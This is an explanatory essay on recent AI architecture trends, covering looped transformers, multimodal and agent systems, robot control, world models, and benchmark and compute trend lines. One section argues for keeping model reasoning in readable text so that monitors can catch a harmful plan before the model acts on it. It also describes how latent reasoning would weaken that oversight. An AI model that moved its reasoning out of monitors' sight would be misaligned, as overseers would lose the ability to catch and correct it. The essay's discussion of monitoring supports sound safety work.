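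The largest recent models that move towards latent reasoning are looped transformers. Two appeared within four days in November 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 26.4 billion weights that runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for every token, giving it the depth of a 48-layer network.

Artificial Analysis gave the looped model the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model of similar size, and estimated that it used 2.8 times less compute. But it wrote 38% more tokens, so looping hadn't replaced written reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab also found that more loops improved work with long inputs but not factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the number of weights.

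The company measured how much reasoning the model can do in its loops without writing it down, using a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Without written steps, running the layers once let that model handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds. Running them three times raised this to about 37 seconds. Its written reasoning got shorter with more loops but stayed legible. On a separate test of step-by-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training.

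Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is far larger, with 750 billion weights, and runs a block of layers twice. Z.ai describes its intelligence as comparable to that of models with two to three trillion weights. The company published no benchmark scores for it (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, reports that Z.ai was holding back the weights until it had finished work on safety, so outsiders could not inspect the network at launch.

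Both models still reason mostly in text. A loop refines the vectors for one token a fixed number of times, and the program then picks a token as before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may also be looped. Raschka mentions a further rumour that it hides its reasoning, but he questions whether the two are connected. They can occur separately, since a company can hide text that its model still writes, and Inkling loops while writing its reasoning in visible text.

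### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Safety researchers have a reason to resist latent reasoning even if it works. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a project from a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, explains that models struggle with complex tasks unless they write out their steps. A monitor that reads those steps may therefore notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. The project tries to push more of the reasoning into text by giving the hidden layers less computation for tokens that are easy to predict.

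The measurements from Inkling suggest that this protection is still mostly intact. If a model can do only 37 seconds' worth of human work without writing, it has to write down at least part of a plan that would take a person an hour. More loops, or a feedback channel like Recycler's, would weaken the protection.

Latent reasoning needn't be completely opaque. When Fan and colleagues converted LOTUS's vectors back into words, the most probable token matched the written solution 71% of the time. But LOTUS had been trained on those solutions, and reinforcement learning on final answers alone would not reward keeping the vectors close to language.

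A company that sees a large gain in capability from latent reasoning will probably adopt it even if the reasoning is harder to read, since competitors could adopt it first. When the gain is small, the loss of readability can be enough reason not to switch, and so far the clearest advantages of latent reasoning are speed and cost. Written steps also help developers find out why an agent failed, so companies have a commercial reason to keep them.

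### What larger tests would have to show

| Prototype | Largest model with results | Result that would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nested learning (Hope) | 1.3 billion weights | New skills gained over thousands of updates with old scores intact, and a clear win over the same model with notes |
| Updates to an existing model's weights | 12 billion weights | Months of learning from real users in a product, with a way to test each update |
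| LOTUS | 3 billion weights | Parity with long written reasoning on hard problems, after reinforcement learning with no solutions to copy |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million weights | Published scores at several sizes, in language as well as puzzles, against transformers with the same data and compute |
| Looped transformers | 26.4 billion weights | Unwritten reasoning on tasks that take people many minutes, with much less text |

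Hope and BDH-CQ need a new network trained from scratch, so at the median lead time they would need a convincing result about now to change frontier models by the end of 2028. Recycler and LOTUS have more time because developers can add them to an existing model. If either spread as fast as written reasoning did, a strong result as late as spring 2028 could still be early enough.

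## New inputs, outputs and bodies in deployed systems

Learning after release and latent reasoning are still mostly confined to research, but the inputs, outputs and organisation of AI products have changed a lot since 2023. At the start of that year, a leading chatbot took in text and replied in text.

| Date | System | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Images as input, though most users had to wait until the autumn |
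| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 (Google) | One model trained from the start on text, images, sound and video |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Speech in and speech out within a single network |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Control of a computer through screenshots |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | A browser agent for subscribers |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Teams of up to 100 agents under one coordinator |
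| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 (Google DeepMind) | Control of a humanoid robot's whole body |

Developers could add abilities like these without giving up the transformer, because attention works on vectors, which don't have to represent words.

### How pictures and sound become tokens

The standard method for images comes from *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Alexey Dosovitskiy, Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google. A program cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so a square is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix converts that list into a vector of the length the network uses, and the program adds a vector that encodes the square's position. The layers then process the squares as they process words. Many chatbots first run the squares through a separate image network and place its output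 vectors among the tokens of the user's question.

Images quickly use up a model's input. In Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, each token covers a square 28 pixels wide, so a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 2,600 tokens. At that rate, 100 screenshots would fill more than a quarter of Kimi K3's million-token input. Agents that work from screenshots are therefore another reason to want attention that takes less computation.

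A model needs an extra step to produce sound as well as take it in. A small network called a codec compresses each short slice of sound into a vector and replaces the vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. It then does the same with the remaining error, using a second list, and so on. With single numbers instead of vectors, 7.3 might become 5 from a list of multiples of five, then 2 from a list of whole numbers, leaving an error of 0.3. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses 12.5 slices per second and eight lists of 2,048 entries. One second of speech therefore becomes 100 tokens of 11 bits each, or 1,100 bits, and the model can predict these tokens much as it predicts words.

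Models can also generate images one token at a time. Meta's Chameleon (2024) generates each image as 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192. Other systems generate images by diffusion instead, though often still with a transformer.

All this is a small change by the size test, but users noticed it. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode chained three models, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. With GPT-4, the average delay was 5.4 seconds. GPT-4o cut that to about a third of a second. It could also respond to a speaker's tone, which a transcript leaves out.

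### From answering questions to operating computers

An agent that uses a computer runs in a loop. A program sends the model a screenshot, the model writes an action such as a click at specific coordinates, and the program carries it out and sends the next screenshot. Chatbots that could read images and call tools already had every part of this loop. Developers mainly had to train the models to choose good actions and recover from bad ones.

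Early agents were poor at operating desktop software. On OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 14.9% when it worked from screenshots alone. OpenAI's first computer-using agent reached 38.1% three months later, while people managed about 72%. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes, with the times taken from simulations. The old and new scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the leading models now do work that would take a person much of a morning.

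Models also use screenshots to check their own work. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 builds games by writing code, viewing the running game and revising the code. In Moonshot's tests of low-level programming, each model had up to 24 hours to work alone.

People's use of AI changed more slowly than the products did. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues, classified messages from a service with about 700 million weekly users. About 49% asked for information or advice, and 40% asked for a piece of work, usually text or code rather than the operation of other software. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found a faster shift among Claude users. The share of conversations in which someone handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Both sets of figures are more than a year old and predate the strongest agents.

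Teams of agents are a large change by the size test. Usually, a lead agent divides the job, starts other agents with their own inputs, and combines their results. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that such a team outperformed a single agent by 90% on its internal test of research questions, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In a related analysis of a web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from more computation, which a team makes easier by dividing the material among several agents' inputs so that none fills up.

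Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5's coordinator to split up work, and reported that teams of up to 100 agents finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than one agent. If that speed-up came from a full team of 100, about a fifth of the work must have run in sequence, so adding more agents would barely help. The agents are the same kind of network as before, so a system's organisation can change greatly without a new kind of network.

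### Robots run by descendants of language models

A robot's movements can also be represented as tokens. For RT-2 (2023), Google divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, then took a language model that could already process images and trained it to output the step numbers. If an arm can move 10 centimetres to either side, each number covers about 0.8 millimetres. Such networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. Some newer ones generate a short sequence of smooth movements using a method related to diffusion, but most still start from a pretrained language model.

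Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes Google DeepMind's latest system as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the previous version was the first in the series to control an entire humanoid, while earlier ones moved only the upper body. The new version ran on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved a lot during a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance in the move to the factory.

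General-purpose language models can also control robots, even though their developers didn't build them for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

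Results varied widely by task. All nine models walked the robot through a warehouse without moving a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever the robot successfully moved a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the models broke it at least once.

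The models wrote and ran code while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement. Companies already divide the work in a similar way. For example, Epoch AI mentions that the robot maker Figure uses OpenAI's models to work out what needs to be done.

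Better software around the model can help as much as a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164. With new tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, in 4 minutes and for $13. Even $13 is far too much for standing up bottles, so for now these results are evidence of ability rather than of a practical product.

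### What success at one task shows

Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of the system in the factories, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. To a person these are nearly the same skill. To insert a bulb, though, a robot must first line up the thread, and a small error at the start ruins the attempt. So it's risky to infer even a closely related ability from a demonstration, let alone general usefulness in a house or factory.

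The Mercedes-Benz result is strong evidence that this kind of model can do one useful job outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence about other jobs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular scenarios and the ability to do many things. A colleague expected the remaining 4% to be hard to achieve. If the 96% refers to single parts, a tray of 20 parts would be free of errors only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰), unless the robot noticed and corrected its mistakes. Infobae reports that it did correct some gaps by itself.

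Errors also add up when a job has many steps. *Robots' Last Exam*, published in late November 2026, tests whether models can complete whole workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16, as Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports. With a simulated robot body, none of the nine models completed any. Yet Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks when everything was set up in advance. At that rate, a five-step workflow would succeed about 6% of the time if the steps were independent, so zero out of 16 isn't very surprising. A modest gain at each step could quickly raise the score for full workflows.

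Success rates differ just as widely on two other simulated tests. Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports almost 90% on the simpler RLBench but 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 household activities.

Athletic displays are weaker evidence still. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes a robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, but argues that dancing and running reveal little about how well a robot can handle objects. It adds that today's best demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most, and that robots still can't learn on the job as workers do. It predicts that these problems will take many years to solve. That may be too pessimistic about the software, given that GPT-6 Astra scored 46 on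 Artificial Analysis' humanoid test and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 71. But robots also have to be cheap, durable and safe near people, and a better language model does little to make them cheaper or more durable.

### World models that generate scenes

The world models that LeCun and others think robots need come in two main kinds. One predicts what a camera would see and produces video, often in response to a user's movements. The other predicts only a compressed description of the next state.

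Google's first Genie (2024) learned from 30,000 hours of video of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the system compared neighbouring frames and summarised the change as one of eight codes. A second part learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because there were only eight codes, they came to stand for actions like jumping or moving right, and a person could then play inside an invented scene by choosing codes. Genie 2 (December 2024) and Genie 3 (August 2025) produced richer three-dimensional scenes that stayed consistent for longer.

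Odyssey, a Californian start-up, opened a free preview of a similar system in the autumn of 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the company trained Odyssey-3 on internet video, recordings of games with the players' key presses, and physics simulations. Its published score on a test of physical realism was 66.1 when a selection method picked one of eight generated videos for each task, and the average without selection was 63.4. More interesting for robotics, Odyssey connected the model to a controller trained on about two hours of play in one video game, and the controller also worked in another game without further training.

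A system from World Labs, AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, handles text, images, video and 3D scenes in one network. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls it an autoregressive diffusion transformer, meaning a transformer that uses diffusion to generate new material from what came before. So a large change in what an AI system produces again came with the familiar transformer architecture.

### World models that predict compressed states

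LeCun's design for predicting at a more abstract level than pixels is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. V-JEPA 2, the version that Meta released in 2025, learns from video with parts hidden. An encoder E turns the incomplete clip x into vectors, and a predictor P uses them to guess the vectors that a second encoder Ē produces at the hidden positions of the complete clip y. Training tries to minimise

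the sum over hidden positions i of ‖P(E(x))ᵢ − Ē(y)ᵢ‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. If the prediction is (0.5, 0.8) and the target is (0.2, 0.9), the penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The penalty compares only vectors, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a car.

If both encoders turned every clip into the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, training adjusts only E and P directly, and Ē follows as a slowly moving average of E. This works well in practice, though it isn't obvious from the formula why. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, instead adds a penalty that forces the vectors to spread out evenly.

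To control a robot, Meta trained a further predictor F, which takes the current state s and a possible movement a and predicts the next state. The program encodes a picture of the goal, tries many candidate movements inside the model, and looks for the one that minimises

‖F(s, a) − E(goal)‖₁

It carries out that movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

*Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that Meta's model, which has 1.2 billion weights, learned from more than a million hours of video but needed only about 62 hours of robot data to learn to control robot arms. It then picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, on arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. Planning with it was up to 30 times faster than with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating world model.

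This is impressive for so little robot data, but people had to help with the planning by supplying pictures of intermediate goals, such as the object in the gripper. H-JEPA, which Wancong Zhang, LeCun and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to remove that need. It stacks several predictors, and the higher ones predict further ahead and produce goals for the lower ones. Transformer notes that planning with world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

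Both the encoder and the predictor of V-JEPA 2 are transformers, so LeCun's approach could succeed completely without replacing the architecture that Rush and Frankle's bet is about. It would still change the training objective, the outputs and the way a system plans.

### What the companies have released

LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), but it hasn't released a product. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes co-founder Michael Rabbat as saying the company was still researching and building. He gave no product plans or dates.

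| Developer | System | What it predicts | Availability by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Atlas | Images, video and 3D scenes | Early access on request |
| Odyssey | Odyssey-3 | Video of a playable scene | Free online preview |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | PAN 2 | Internal states, then video | Weights and code |
| Meta | V-JEPA 2 | Internal states | Weights and code |
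| AMI Labs | None yet | Internal states | Nothing |

PAN 2 combines the two approaches. It predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns the result into video, which makes it possible to compare the prediction with real events (WAM, *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events*, 2026).

Video and playable scenes have reached users first, probably because people can enjoy them directly. A compressed state is useful only once a planner and a robot can act on it, so AMI's lack of a product is weak evidence against LeCun's idea. It does make a change in deployed systems by the end of 2027 less likely.

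### Can language models learn how the physical world works?

LeCun compares machines with teenage drivers, who get far less practice. Transformer reports that the system behind Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles, while a learner in Florida must log 50 supervised hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a teenager has already spent years seeing and moving, but LeCun's point is that such general experience of the world should make it possible to learn each new skill with little practice.

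LeCun and Balestriero have since offered more direct evidence. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports their claim that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. A better picture should help a robot, but it must still lead to better actions.

Language models have done things that the strong version of LeCun's claim seems to rule out. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot from camera images. On a test of picking out the right object, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts, at about $5 per attempt, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier test. Another group connected Astra to a Toyota Corolla, and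 after a few tries the model drove the car round a small course of cones in a car park. Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 didn't get past halfway, according to Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro*.

LeCun could reply that these models learned from images as well as text, and that they fail where physical understanding matters most. The pattern of failures gives him some support. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at why Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well when the difficulty lay in general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern. Astra would have lost the lead if the test had included a few more precision tasks.

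But language models would show the same pattern if they simply lacked practice with robots. Gemini Robotics 2.5, whose family grew out of a language model, handled loose metal parts in a working factory after robot training. That makes it hard to maintain that models of this kind can't acquire physical skills. LeCun's narrower claim, that they learn such skills inefficiently, is still plausible, and the best figure supporting it is V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of robot data. But Odyssey says its video-generating model also learned to control robot arms from a few dozen hours of demonstrations, so the efficiency may come from pretraining on video, whether or not the model predicts compressed states.

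No published test has compared a vision-language-action model with a JEPA model on the same robot and tasks, using the same hours of robot data. The factory's 96% and V-JEPA 2's 65% to 80% can't be compared, because the factory result came after weeks of extra training for a known job, while V-JEPA 2 worked in laboratories that weren't in its training data. If a matched test showed that a JEPA model could learn new jobs with a tenth of the robot data, robot makers would have a strong reason to switch, since people have to collect that data by hand. They might keep a language model to interpret instructions and decide what to do.

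## What trend lines in capability, compute and efficiency can show

People who expect AI to be transformed soon usually take several years of gains as quick as GPT-6.2 Astra's on the humanoid test and extend the trend. Most of these forecasts are based on an index of benchmark scores, the length of tasks that models can finish, or the growth of computing power.

### An index made from many benchmarks

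A single benchmark makes a poor trend line, because within one to three years the best models tend to get nearly everything right, as Epoch AI points out. The research group's own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, therefore merges 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

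expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A program looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. It can compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models were run on both of their tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The slope matters a great deal for how progress looks. Here are two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150:

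| Capability of the model | Score if a = 0.1 | Score if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 95% |
| 174 | 92% | 99.9% |

Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, models would take about three years to go from 10% to 90% on the shallow benchmark and one year on the steep one. Scores on a single benchmark can therefore jump suddenly even when the index is rising steadily.

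In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points on its capability index, five more than the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. A line that starts from GPT-5 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then, so the new model was roughly half a year ahead of it. One record doesn't establish a faster trend, but other figures also suggest that progress has sped up. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites an outside estimate that Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

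A single number can roughly summarize a model's capability. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others, though there is plenty of room for exceptions. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

The index can't show whether AI systems are changing in form, because its only inputs are benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, notes that the model uses no information about time or compute. It also uses none about design, so a hybrid with linear attention and an ordinary transformer would get the same number if they had the same scores.

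### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures capability in hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

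chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are. The agent itself is usually several times faster than a person.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's public data file as of October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

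| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

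For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a k of about 0.8. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and 34% on a 40-hour task. The 50% horizon can be misleading on its own, since Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but practically the same 80% horizon.

METR's fit since 2023 has the horizon doubling every 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, provides the newest measurements and adds much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the main results are that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These results agree with the older fit. Starting from 17.4 hours in April and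 doubling every 129 days, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in the second week of September, the month of Astra's release.

The agreement is limited evidence, since almost any result would fall within an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The slope of the trend is much better known than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If people need twice as long for every task, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

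If the doubling continued for two years from September 2026, models could finish tasks of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, with a 50% success rate. The ends of METR's interval give estimates of half a working year and more than two and a half working years. That would be a dramatic change in capability, but the curve cannot show whether those models would be transformers.

### Effective compute

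Forecasters also extrapolate what goes into the models. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it, and Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The factors multiply:

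1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to a factor of 10 a year, which compounds to 100 over two years and ten billion over ten. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and chips for 17%.

The uncertainty is large and compounds. A more recent estimate for algorithms is sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5. With the earlier estimate, the product would be 4.5 if spending stopped growing and nothing else changed. A tenfold rise in effective compute doesn't necessarily make a model ten times as capable. Genewein and colleagues think the effect on capability could be anything from linear to exponential growth.

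Only the factor for algorithms relates to form, and most of its improvement could come from better data, tuning or code. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain from Kimi K2 to K3, about a year apart, which is slightly below the threefold yearly trend even though K3 had a largely new core. This suggests that a developer can change the core and still make an ordinary year's progress.

### How much of the gain came from the transformer

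If most past efficiency gains came from a single change in core architecture, continuing the trend would depend on someone finding another. If they came from hundreds of small improvements, the trend could continue for years with the present architecture. Published estimates of how much each contributed vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the roughly nine years it covered. Its central estimate was that the transformer contributed a factor of about seven. On a logarithmic scale, that is 20% of the total gain, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

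Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments found that the transformer's lead over older recurrent networks grows with compute, get a much larger share. To see why the lead can grow, suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the recurrent network and C⁻ᵇ for the transformer, where C is the compute and b is larger than a. To match a recurrent network trained with compute C, the transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(a/b). The saving is therefore proportional to

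C / C^(a/b) = C^(1 − a/b)

which rises with C. If a were 80% of b, a thousand times more compute would make the transformer's advantage four times as large, without anyone improving the transformer.

In small models, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold from every change they tested, including the transformer. For the compute of 2017, they estimate that the transformer alone was worth a factor of 77. By 2023 the total had grown to about 3,360:

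| Change | Factor at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

They conclude that progress is more punctuated than smooth curves suggest, and that future gains may depend on fundamentally new architectures.

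This result depends on a huge extrapolation, though, because their largest transformer had 29 million weights and the 2023 figures are for training runs many thousands of times bigger. A small error in the recurrent network's exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably. Hardly anyone has studied how to tune recurrent networks at large scale, so the real gap may be smaller. They also left out reinforcement learning and had to rely on other people's estimates for the effect of better data.

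Genewein and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the gains came largely from many incremental changes. The best illustration is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up, with an average gain of only 4.4% per step. But the contest measures training time, so code that uses the chips better helps as much as a better algorithm, and a trick that works for a tiny model may do nothing for a large one.

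Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with recurrent networks, their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are twice as efficient at both the start and the end, so their efficiency advantage doesn't grow. No one has trained a frontier model as an old-style recurrent network for years, so the ordinary transformer is the right baseline for estimating what developers will gain next year. Against that baseline, the known gains are mostly small but add up.

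Written reasoning is the large exception. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer costs much more. At the rate Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute takes a year to grow that much. The gain came from changes to the learning regime and the reasoning medium, while the core stayed the same.

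### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a striking recent example of rapid change. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the results, which appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

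Anyone who said in March that systems like these couldn't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game was wrong by November. The evidence suggests that this improvement didn't require a new core in Astra. The two setups ran the same model, so the last 30 points came from the software around it, which belongs to organisation. Claude Fable 5.2, from a competitor, scored 79% on the standard setup, so if a secret new core were responsible, two companies would have needed one at the same time.

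Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the rise from 1% to 70% could have happened without a break in the trend. At 14 points a year, the best models gained a little over nine points in those eight months. For a gain of that size to raise the score so much, the benchmark would need an unusually steep slope of about 0.6, twice that of the steep example above. Developers could also have trained their models on many games of this kind, which would raise this score more than others.

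None of this rules out a new design. GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer, and its successor may have inherited the loop. Extra passes through the layers might well help with games. Testing this would require running an older model in the adapted setup and running the new network with its loops switched off, much as ARC Prize tested the components of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model separately. Only OpenAI can run the second test.

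### Work that no program can grade

In the same month, Epoch AI published a test in which it gave six recent models tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best results were in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

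GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are practically tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gap this large makes the index a weak guide to which model will be useful in an office.

METR's update offers similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

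Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause of this gap. It works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. If that is the cause, training the same network differently may close the gap. A sceptic like LeCun or Sutton would expect the gap to persist even then. We can't yet tell which view is right, because Epoch AI and METR have each published only one round of results of this kind, which is too few to show a trend.

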